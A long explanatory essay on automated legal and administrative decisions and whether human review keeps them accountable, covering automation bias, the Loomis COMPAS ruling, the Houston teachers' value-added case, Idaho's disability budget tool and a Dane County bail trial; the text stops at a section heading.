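# Automated legal decisions and whether human review keeps them accountable

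## What automated legal decisions are and what human review is for

An automated decision, in law and public administration, is a decision about a person's rights or duties that software makes, recommends or substantially shapes. Australian social security law has let a computer program make such decisions since 2001, and the Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), counted 46 pieces of primary legislation with similar provisions. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, reports in *Public law litigation in the automated state* that by 2025 its register listed 55 algorithmic tools used in administrative decision-making. Most of the Australian systems apply fixed rules to the facts on file. Others infer a likely outcome from past cases. The newest use large language models, AI systems that learn from text and can summarise documents,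 answer questions or draft a judgment.

The usual safeguard is human review, meaning any step at which a person can accept, change or reject the software's output, before the decision or on appeal. How much review can achieve depends on how work is split between the software and the person, and there are four common arrangements.

Software can take part in a legal decision in four ways. It can decide alone, as when a program applies a statutory formula to set a rate of payment and no official looks at the case unless somebody complains. It can make a recommendation to the person who decides, as when a judge reads a risk score before setting bail, or a benefits officer opens a file because a program flagged it for fraud. It can summarise the file, so that the official reads one page of extracted facts instead of two hundred pages of interviews. It can also draft a document for a person to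 sign, such as a pre-filled decision letter. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) notes that some judges now use generative AI to help write judgments.

How a reviewer can check a decision depends on whether the software recommends an outcome, summarizes the file or drafts the decision. A reviewer who receives a recommendation can check it against the file. A reviewer who receives a summary won't see a fact the software left out unless they go back to the original file. A draft already includes reasons, so the signed decision can contain full and fluent reasons that no person had in mind when deciding.

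A person can also be the formal decision-maker when software in effect makes the decision. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of an official who signs a recommended decision after little or no analysis of the data. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without an examination that could have led to a different result. Some legislators have started to account for software's role in decisions that people formally make. The law firm Hamilton Locke explains in *Transparency in automated decision-making* that, from 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose the kinds of decisions that a program makes alone and the kinds in which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision.

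The central worry about human review is that reviewers stop checking automated output because it looks neutral. If nobody has checked the output, nobody can give the real reasons for the decision. A person who cannot get those reasons cannot show what went wrong, so the error stands. Critics often assert all of this together, but each step is a separate factual claim that needs its own kind of evidence. Surveys can give evidence of whether people see the output as neutral, experiments with planted errors can show whether reviewers check it, and appeal records can show whether errors survive. One claim can also be false while the next is true. For example, a judge may distrust a score but follow it anyway because departing from it takes effort.

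### Why an output looks neutral

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court, commit fraud or default. It usually reaches the reviewer as a number, or as a single word such as "high". The number is a forecast based on other people who share some of the person's recorded traits, but it looks like a measurement. A fixed formula is also more consistent than any group of judges, because it always gives the same score for the same inputs, and it is easy to mistake that consistency for correctness. A formula that gives too much weight to unemployment will do so in every case. The score also has no visible author. Defence counsel can suggest that the probation officer who signed a report disliked the defendant, but the people who built the score worked elsewhere, perhaps years earlier, and never met anyone in the courtroom.

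Psychologists have documented plenty of bias in judges, and Peluso Lopes describes how advocates of automation contrast fallible judges with a supposedly objective machine. This comparison seems to persuade people. In research that the University of Exeter reported in *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, people viewed AI more favourably after thinking about the limits of human decision-makers.

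*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, shows where people make value choices in producing a risk score. Developers fit a formula to records of past cases, and those records reflect how the police and courts acted at the time. Leaving race out of the formula does not fully solve this problem, because other inputs, such as age, correlate with race in American criminal data.

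Then someone has to choose the outcome to predict. A court cares about whether the defendant will commit a crime, but the data usually show only whether the police arrested the defendant again or a court convicted them. Many crimes never enter the records, and how many do depends partly on how much policing a district gets, so two equally law-abiding people can have different recorded risks. Failure to appear in court is easier to measure accurately, since the court itself observes it.

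The last choice is the threshold: someone must decide whether a probability of, say, 35 per cent counts as "high risk". A lower threshold catches more of the people who would have offended, but it also marks more people who would not have. No statistical method can determine how many people who would not have offended a society should detain in order to hold one who would. Whoever sets the threshold makes that decision, and a judge who is given only the word "high" cannot see what was decided.

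Value choices also enter summaries and drafts when someone selects what to include. In an example from Peluso Lopes, the developer of a tool for analysing precedents leaves an inconvenient line of cases out of its dataset, and the judge who relies on the tool cannot see the gap.

On the whole, the public does not seem to see these outputs as neutral. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, gave 488 Germans a scenario in which an AI tool settles a landlord-tenant dispute without a human judge. Some respondents hoped for more neutral decisions, but far more mentioned saving time, and the risks they named most often were AI errors and the lack of a human element. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2018 American survey in which 56 per cent of respondents found the use of automated risk scores for people up for parole unacceptable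 and 42 per cent found it acceptable. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that ordinary people rate proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human one, though a hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap.

So the first link is weaker than critics tend to assume, at least for the public. But these studies collected opinions about hypothetical machines and did not observe officials at work. An official with a heavy caseload and a deadline could have all of these doubts and still accept the score.

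### When the reviewer stops checking

Automation bias means accepting a system's output, or failing to look further, when other available evidence shows that the output is wrong. The idea comes from aviation. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in "glass cockpits", where computer displays replace most of the dials, and described people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. This shortcut produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when a judge overlooks a precedent that the research tool left out. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a caseworker stops an honest claimant's benefit because of a false fraud flag, even though payslips in the file contradict it.

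Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment for NASA that measured how often people miss events when an automated aid fails to alert them and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simplified flight task on a computer, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always right. On six of the hundred events, the aid failed to give a prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did.

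The students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. They still preferred it to gauges that they knew to be accurate, so scepticism evidently does little to prevent over-reliance. Peluso Lopes points to research that may explain this: a heavy mental workload increases reliance on automation even where trust is low, and judges often regard themselves as overburdened.

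The same experiment also provides the best argument for keeping the aid. Over all hundred events, students who had the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for those who did not. The aid caused some new errors but prevented more than it caused.

It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to law. The students had seconds to react, and their gauges were always right. A judge has longer, but a bail hearing has no equivalent of those gauges, so a wrong score is much harder to recognise. There is evidence of automation bias with newer technology too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the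 public sector, add that it affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training, and that people seem to use algorithms more discerningly when they must answer for the result.

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's output because it comes from a machine, even when it is the better guide. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises research in which people disregard even good algorithmic advice because they are more sensitive to its errors, particularly in morally charged fields such as criminal justice. American judges override risk scores often enough that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of over-reliance so far. Reviewers may also show selective adherence, following the advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believed. Zerilli and colleagues found some evidence of this among officials. A high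 override rate therefore does not prove that anyone is checking, because an official could accept every flag against people who already looked suspicious and dismiss the rest without examining any of them.

### Reasons, corrections and consequences

Accountability for a decision means that someone can give the reasons for it, can correct it, and bears consequences if it was wrong. People often talk about human review as if it provided all three.

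In an invented case, a city's software matches benefit claimants against payroll records and flags a cleaner named Ruth Keller for undeclared income. The wages belong to another Ruth Keller, but a caseworker glances at the flag and stops the payments. Keller asks for an internal review, and five weeks later a second official looks at her bank statements, restores the benefit and pays the arrears. The review has corrected the error, but the second official doesn't know why the program matched the two records, so the letter to Keller says only that the office has "revised" its decision. Keller is not reimbursed for the late fees she paid on her rent, while the caseworker and the software company have lost nothing. The program will make the same match next month.

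Each of the other parts can also occur without the rest. If the second official could explain the matching rule perfectly but had no authority to depart from it, Keller would get reasons but no money. If the city settled her lawsuit without admitting anything, it would have borne a consequence, but she still would not know what had happened.

Different things can leave a legal decision without reasons. With some machine-learning systems, even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result, as the Attorney-General's Department acknowledges. Such systems are rarer in criminal courts than the public debate suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk instruments in use are older statistical formulas. One of the best known in the United States, the Public Safety Assessment, builds its score from nine factors with rounded weights. Explainability is the degree to which someone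 can state the reasons for an output in a form that a person can check and dispute, and the Assessment's is high. But the weights explain only the score, not why a judge detained someone. If the judge simply followed the score, there is no other reason for the detention that anyone could disclose.

Under British administrative law, an official with discretion must actually exercise it, and Zerilli and colleagues think that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches this rule. However, Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argued in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) that automated processes can leave a good audit trail for later review, which most human decision-makers do not.

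### Who reviews, and what they can see

Higher reviewers can catch errors that the first reviewer misses. New York City's welfare office had a typical series of reviews in 1968. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss it with the recipient before recommending to a supervisor that payments end. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could add a written statement. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped. The recipient could then appear in person before an independent hearing officer, question the witnesses and recover the withheld payments, and after that could go to court.

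People at the lowest levels of review act early but see little beyond their own office's file, while those at higher levels see more of the dispute but arrive late. An independent tribunal can usually hear the claimant and replace the decision with its own. A judge on judicial review mostly asks whether the decision was lawful, and typically sends an unlawful one back. Under Australia's main judicial review statute, courts generally review final decisions and not the steps leading to them, according to the Attorney-General's Department. A score is often only one of those steps, so the judge may never examine the software that produced it. A jury sees only the evidence that the parties and the judge put before it, and although it can acquit a defendant, it cannot order anyone to fix a program.

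In England and Wales, according to the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), internal reviews settle many more social security, immigration and tax claims than tribunals and courts do, although appeals in some areas succeed at a high rate. The commission also considers judicial review poorly suited to scrutinising automated decisions, because public law developed to hold human officials to account. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) found people slightly more willing to take legal action over a bad decision by an algorithm than over one by a human, so reluctance to complain is probably not the main reason few cases go further.

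The timing of a hearing matters as much as access to one. Timing decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the leading US Supreme Court case on procedural due process, the constitutional requirement of notice, a fair hearing and a neutral decision-maker before the state takes liberty or property. One of the New York welfare recipients who sued had lost her benefits because her landlady wrongly reported that her husband visited every night. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a law review comment, recounts that she waited four months for a hearing, and in that time she and her four small children lost their apartment. The Court held that a hearing after the money stops comes too late for people who have nothing else to live on. Before ending benefits, the state must tell recipients its reasons, let them speak to the person who decides, and let them confront and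 cross-examine adverse witnesses. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original determination, and should state the reasons and evidence for the result. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed ineligible, with little hope of recovering the money. The majority accepted that cost. Its remedy assumes, however, that somebody at the hearing knows why the state acted. Unlike a landlady, who can answer questions about what she saw, an official who received a fraud score may only be able to repeat it.

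## Secret formulas and due process in Loomis and the Houston teachers' case

Like an official with a fraud score, the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, could repeat the software's result but could not explain how the software had reached it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that a judge may consider such a score, subject to conditions.

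### What the judge saw

Prosecutors said Loomis was the driver in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he drove the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea deal, the prosecution dropped the other three charges, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

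Before the hearing, the judge received a background report that included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk tool that Northpointe, now called Equivant, built to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. The program uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and compares the defendant with a larger group. It produces a chart with three bars that rate, from one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

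The background report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including on supervision, and the risk tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision, against a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

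Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis could see the bars and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, but neither he nor the judge could find out how much each answer counted. An expert witness for Loomis later testified that the judge did not know whether the program had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The formula behind COMPAS may have been fairly simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, in which each trait adds or subtracts points. Anyone can follow a weighted sum once they have the weights. If the reconstruction is right, Loomis couldn't check his score because of a business decision to keep the formula secret, not because the software was too complex.

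### Why Loomis lost

Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process in three ways. He had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but he could not check a secret calculation. He had a right to an individualized sentence, but the score described a group. COMPAS also took his sex into account, which he said a sentencing judge may not do.

On accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge based a death sentence partly on a report that the defence had not seen in full. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought Loomis was better off than Gardner because he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. He could correct any errors in the 21 answers, one of which recorded twelve arrests, and use other evidence to argue that the score was too high.

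That leaves out how the program turns the answers into a score. If a fault made the program count every arrest twice, all 21 answers would still be correct, and a defendant who checked them would find no error.

The justices also looked at whether COMPAS worked, and the evidence was mixed. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same department used the usual measure of accuracy, the "area under the curve", and found that the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. A value of 0.70 means that if one person who reoffended and one who did not are picked at random, the tool gives the reoffender the higher score about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Wisconsin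 had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population.

The corrections department's own guidance supported Loomis's argument about individual sentencing. Under that guidance, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a poor record on supervision would score medium or high for violence, even if they had never committed a violent offence. The court answered that the score was only one piece of information among many. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases, and the justices expected judges to use their discretion too. They accepted that a sentence based mainly on the score would raise due-process problems.

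Because the formula was secret, neither side could prove how the program used sex to calculate Loomis's score. Loomis believed that being male added to his score, while the state believed that the program compared men with other men. The court held that the disagreement didn't matter and approved the use of sex without knowing which account was correct. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

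The sentencing judge's statement at a later hearing probably decided the case. He said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and that the score had only reinforced his view of the other factors. The justices concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the original hearing, where he named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. A judge also has no good way of knowing what he would have done if he had not seen the score.

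The score also overlapped with the evidence it was said to reinforce. According to Northpointe's own guide, the scores come largely from criminal history, and the judge had already read Loomis's. To some extent he was counting the same arrests twice, and without knowing the weights he could not tell how much of the score was new information.

### Whether a judge can act on a warning

The ruling limits what judges may do with COMPAS. They can use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help decide whether someone can live safely in the community, and to set the terms of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score cannot be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every background report that includes a COMPAS assessment has to list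 these limits and should give five written cautions:

- The maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
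- The tool was meant for decisions by the corrections department and not for sentencing.

A judge who reads all these cautions and then sees that the defendant scored eight can act on two of them. She can respond to the caution about the tool's purpose by setting the chart aside when she decides on prison, and to the caution about groups by looking for facts that the questionnaire missed, such as a serious illness. The others give her a reason to doubt the eight but don't help her decide how much to adjust it, or whether to keep it or ignore it. If the defendant is black, she can't work out from them whether to treat the score as a seven or a five. If Wisconsin differs from the national sample, the real risk could be higher or lower.

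With the weights, she could see how much of the eight came from arrests she already knew about, or that the defendant got points for losing a job because of this arrest. But she could not learn from them how many people who score an eight reoffend in Wisconsin, or whether the figure differs by race. For that she needs a local study, which a state could publish without disclosing the formula.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted trial judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She admitted that her court did not understand the tool. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and over her dissent they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. A trial judge with a list of cautions seems unlikely to understand it any better. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider"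 a score but not "rely" on it, though a transcript will often not show which a judge did.

An Iowa case shows why. According to Midpage's case summary *State of Iowa v. Demetrias Martin*, the trial judge acknowledged that a risk assessment deserved limited weight because its method was not transparent, then imposed the same sentence, citing the effect on the victim and the community. The sentence may well have been right, but the record would look much the same whether the judge had discounted the assessment, ignored it or followed it without saying so.

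The caution about race refers to a dispute that began seven weeks before the ruling, when ProPublica published an analysis of the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica reported that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white defendants as higher risk, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Statisticians later showed that much of the disagreement was about what fairness means. If two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, a score that corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in both will generally produce more false alarms in the group with the higher rate.

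The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts. Defendants elsewhere can still raise the issue, but they have to do it at the right time. According to a summary from the Iowa Judicial Branch (2025), the Iowa Court of Appeals did not decide in a February 2025 case whether the use of a risk assessment was proper, because the defendant had not preserved that challenge.

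### The teachers who could not check their scores

Ten months after Loomis lost, teachers in Houston had more success challenging a different secret formula. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the Houston school district began in 2011 to rate teachers partly by "value added", an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores by comparing the growth in a teacher's pupils' results with the state average for the same grade or course, then dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance. A score between −1 and 1 counted as no detectable difference, and anything below −2 was "well below" average.

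Because the ratings used cut-offs, a small difference could change a teacher's category. If a hypothetical teacher's pupils fell three points short of average growth, a standard error of 1.6 would give her an index of about −1.9 and rate her "below" average. Lowering the standard error to 1.4 would move the index to about −2.1 and put her in the lowest category. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined ineffectiveness by these scores.

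SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores, and it conceded that no teacher could reproduce their own. The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher would, could not reproduce the scores either. Even when someone found a mistake in a teacher's score, the district would not promptly correct it. To do so, it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's results.

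Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The controllers lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine, but the samples were no longer available for a second test. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had been able to question its director. The appeals court held that this was not enough, because they could not check their own results. Smith thought the teachers were in the same position, and that theirs was worse in one respect, because drug testing is routine while measuring a teacher's quality is still controversial.

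The district objected that due process does not entitle employees to a company's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the secrets did not give the district a right to violate its employees' rights. The remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", so SAS could keep its code secret and the district could stop using the scores to dismiss people.

The teachers' other claims failed. One of their own experts accepted that the scores were somewhat related to teachers' effect on test results, and the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise measures. On this reasoning, a school district may use a poor measure to rate its teachers, but it may not dismiss them based on scores they cannot check.

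Smith's opinion only allowed the due-process claim to go to trial, and the trial never happened. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the two sides settled that October. Under the main term, described in a press release from the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district would not use the scores to fire a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. No appeals court reviewed Smith's reasoning, so it carries less authority than Loomis.

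The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Smith cited Loomis in a footnote as a case in which the score did not determine the outcome. That is the obvious difference, but Houston had also argued that its score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith looked at the district's targets and policies and did not believe this, whereas the Wisconsin justices accepted the sentencing judge's statement that the score had not determined the sentence. The courts also disagreed about what a person needs in order to check a score. In Wisconsin it was enough to see the inputs and the result, while in Texas the teachers also needed to be able to test the calculation.

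Oddly, someone facing prison got less due process than someone facing the loss of a job. This is partly because the usual rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, while the Texas court's precedents entitled a teacher to reasons detailed enough to reveal an error.

### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho used software to decide how much to spend on home care for adults with developmental disabilities. One of these adults, known in court as K.W., was 30, had severe epilepsy and needed care around the clock. The class-action complaint, posted by the civil liberties group ACLU of Idaho (2019), alleged that the state had cut some budgets by as much as 42 per cent without explanation.

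The software used simple arithmetic, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor visited the person and filled in a form about needs such as feeding, nursing and mobility. The program started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman began with $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before further adjustments.

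To calculate the budget amounts, the state began with 3,512 past records, but so many had errors or gaps that the statistical software could use only 733. One of the rejected records gave a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 per cent of participants, but the state had never checked how many people actually received too little.

Human review did catch errors in Idaho while it lasted. Participants could ask officials to reconsider the software's figure, and officials raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with the worst budgets presumably had the most reason to ask, so this is not the tool's overall error rate. Idaho then abolished the step. Afterwards, a programme manager could raise a budget only to protect a person's "health and safety", a phrase that no regulation defined, and did not have to explain a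 refusal. A hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget.

Participants who suspected a scoring mistake also had no way to prove it on appeal, because the assessor's scores came from a copyrighted booklet that the state would not let them use at hearings. Assessors added up points over many pages and copied them by hand onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

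A federal appeals court had already held in the same case that notices must give the reasons for a cut, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) explains. The 2016 decision went further, holding that the tool was so unreliable that using it violated due process. It ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests, write a standard for "health and safety", give reasons for refusals, disclose the relevant parts of the booklet and make sure every participant had someone competent to help with an appeal.

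### Weighing a secret score

The Idaho court reached these results with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. Judges weigh three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Roughly, if a mistake would cause a person a loss of L, and a safeguard costing C would lower the chance of that mistake by p, the Constitution requires the safeguard when L × p is greater than C. Judges don't calculate these values, but the formula shows why a small reduction in error can justify a safeguard when the loss is severe.

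The Wisconsin justices never did this weighing for COMPAS. Loomis's private interest was years of liberty, about as serious an interest as there is outside a capital case.

The risk of error was considerable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of sentencing tools in which studies with more than 500 people reported an area under the curve between 0.57 and 0.75. This means that when the tools compare a reoffender with a non-reoffender, they rate the non-reoffender as the higher risk in roughly 25 to 43 per cent of cases. The effect on sentences is smaller, because judges consider other evidence and often depart from the scores.

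The value of a further safeguard depends on which errors it would catch. Loomis already had the list of answers, which could expose a wrong arrest count. Giving the weights to a defence expert could expose a faulty calculation or a factor that the judge had already counted. A Wisconsin validation study could show that the scores were too high for everyone. None of these safeguards would make a mediocre predictor good, because most of the error comes from the difficulty of predicting what people will do.

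The government's interest was mainly in keeping a useful tool at a reasonable cost. Publishing the formula might have driven Northpointe away. Showing it to one expert, under a court order not to pass it on, would have threatened the company much less. With years of prison at stake, it is difficult to see how the government's interest could justify refusing even that much disclosure.

The Idaho court compared the options similarly when it considered the booklet. It took seriously the publisher's fear of losing sales, but a protective order covering only the relevant scoring pages would reduce that harm. A complete ban on disclosure would leave participants unable to challenge errors that were quite likely to occur.

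### The case for explanations and the replies

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, made the general argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008), eight years before Loomis. When an agency makes a rule for everyone, it normally has to announce the rule and let the public comment. When it applies the rule to one person, that person gets notice and a hearing. Software blurs the line between making a rule and applying it. Programmers who turn a benefits policy into code have to settle questions that the policy left open, and they sometimes get the policy wrong, as they did with hundreds of rules in Colorado's benefits system. In effect they have made new rules without giving anyone outside the agency a chance to object. A claimant who then asks for a hearing may face an official who doesn't know which rule the computer applied but is inclined to trust it.

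Citron wanted automated systems to keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. She also called for agencies to release source code, test their software and let people make the decisions that need discretion.

She also saw a weakness in the *Mathews* test. Hiring an expert to examine a program looks too expensive when only one claimant stands to benefit, although the same fault may affect thousands. Idaho's programme had about 3,600 participants, so an error rate of 10 to 15 per cent meant that between 360 and 540 people had inadequate budgets. K.W.'s class action let the court consider all of them together. The Houston teachers sued with a union of more than 6,100 members, while Loomis appealed alone.

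Later writers applied similar arguments to sentencing. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the Wisconsin court had failed to protect due process. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* distinguishes an offender's right to know the scores from the right to information about the algorithm. Loomis had the scores but little information about the algorithm.

One reply is that human judges are opaque too, since nobody can inspect how a judge weighs each factor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court repeated its earlier warning about conclusions that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment", and observed that judges had often decided matters such as the length of supervision by intuition. This is a good argument for using a published formula but a much weaker one for using a secret formula, because the judge still makes the final decision and the defendant now faces two things that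 nobody can inspect. A judge at least has to state reasons, and an appeal court can reverse a sentence if those reasons are improper.

Another reply is that testing protects people better than explanation does. Few drivers who fail a breath test understand how the device works, and they rely on the state to certify it. The Texas opinion mentions such certification in a footnote and adds that nothing similar yet existed for teachers' scores. Testing can also reveal problems that an explanation would not. Idaho's table of dollar amounts might look sensible to a reader, and only a comparison with people's needs would show how many budgets were too low.

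Testing measures how often a system is wrong, but a person appealing a decision needs to know whether it was wrong in their case. A program that matches payroll records could pass a test with 99 per cent accuracy and still confuse two women called Ruth Keller. Someone has to look at the reasons for that match to find the mistake. Citron asked for both testing and explanation, and the Idaho court ordered both.

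Disclosure might also let people manipulate their scores. The publisher of Idaho's booklet warned of "teaching to the test", and the worry is reasonable where a score depends on an interview, since a family that knew which answers raised the budget could exaggerate. The worry is much weaker where the agency already holds the facts, since Loomis could not have reduced his twelve arrests by learning how many points each one added. Showing people the scoring only after an assessment removes much of the remaining risk, although Idaho reassesses participants every year, so some could use what they learned the next time.

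### When a court orders disclosure

Idaho settled after the 2016 ruling. According to The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, participants gained the right to copy their assessment records, including the assessor's scoring booklet. The state also agreed to replace the budget tool and chose an assessment from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, but the same secrecy problem then arose with the new publisher.

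The association refused to let participants see the user's manual under any circumstances, even though it sold the manual on its website. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) records that the participants' lawyers asked only that a person whose budget fell be allowed to see the manual on request, after the assessment and after acknowledging the copyright restrictions. The ACLU of Idaho quotes Magistrate Judge Candy Dale's ruling that barring access throughout the process was "antithetical to principles of due process". The state asked the court to reconsider, but the court let the ruling stand in 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

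The association would no longer work with Idaho, and the state had to start again. The state was almost three years past its deadline and still had no new tool when the US District Court for the District of Idaho issued its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). The court held the state in contempt for delaying the new tool without asking for more time, but did not blame it for choosing a tool with a secret manual. A working group that included the participants' lawyers had reviewed the options, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether people could see the manual.

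Meanwhile, Idaho kept using the tool that the court had found unreliable in 2016, though participants could keep their earlier budgets if those were higher. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page last updated in November 2025, describes a court-appointed special master working with the state and disabled residents on a replacement. Idaho could have avoided at least part of this delay by asking about the manual before it chose the tool, when the publisher would only have lost a sale by refusing.

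## Judges and caseworkers given risk scores

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS risk score. Nobody can test that claim in a single case, but researchers can test it across many cases by showing judges the score in some and withholding it in others. The first field trial to do this with a modern risk score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports its early results.

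### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides how the person can leave jail before trial. The commissioner can accept a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or require cash bail. The research trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor formula mentioned earlier. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from one to six, and flags some people as a risk for violent crime. A set of rules then turns those scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

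A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them in even-numbered cases, and nothing from the tool in the rest. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into. In both groups the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes mentioned that the defendant had a job or family in the area.

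The early results cover 1,891 people. Commissioners ordered signature bonds for 705 of the 943 people in the group without printouts and 705 of the 948 in the group with them, so overall leniency hardly differed between the groups.

The printout could change who gets which kind of bond without changing the totals. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared every decision with the tool's recommendation, including recommendations the commissioner never saw. Decisions matched 69.9 per cent of the hidden recommendations and 75.5 per cent of the visible ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70 per cent as the rate for judges who had the printout, when it is the rate for judges without it. The printout accounts for only about 5.6 percentage points of the agreement. The rest would have happened anyway, presumably because the commissioner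 and the tool both treat a long criminal record as a sign of risk.

When the commissioner and the tool disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. Among people whose printout the commissioner saw, 162 got a signature bond when the tool had recommended cash, and 70 had to post cash when it had recommended a signature bond.

### Counting errors that nobody can observe

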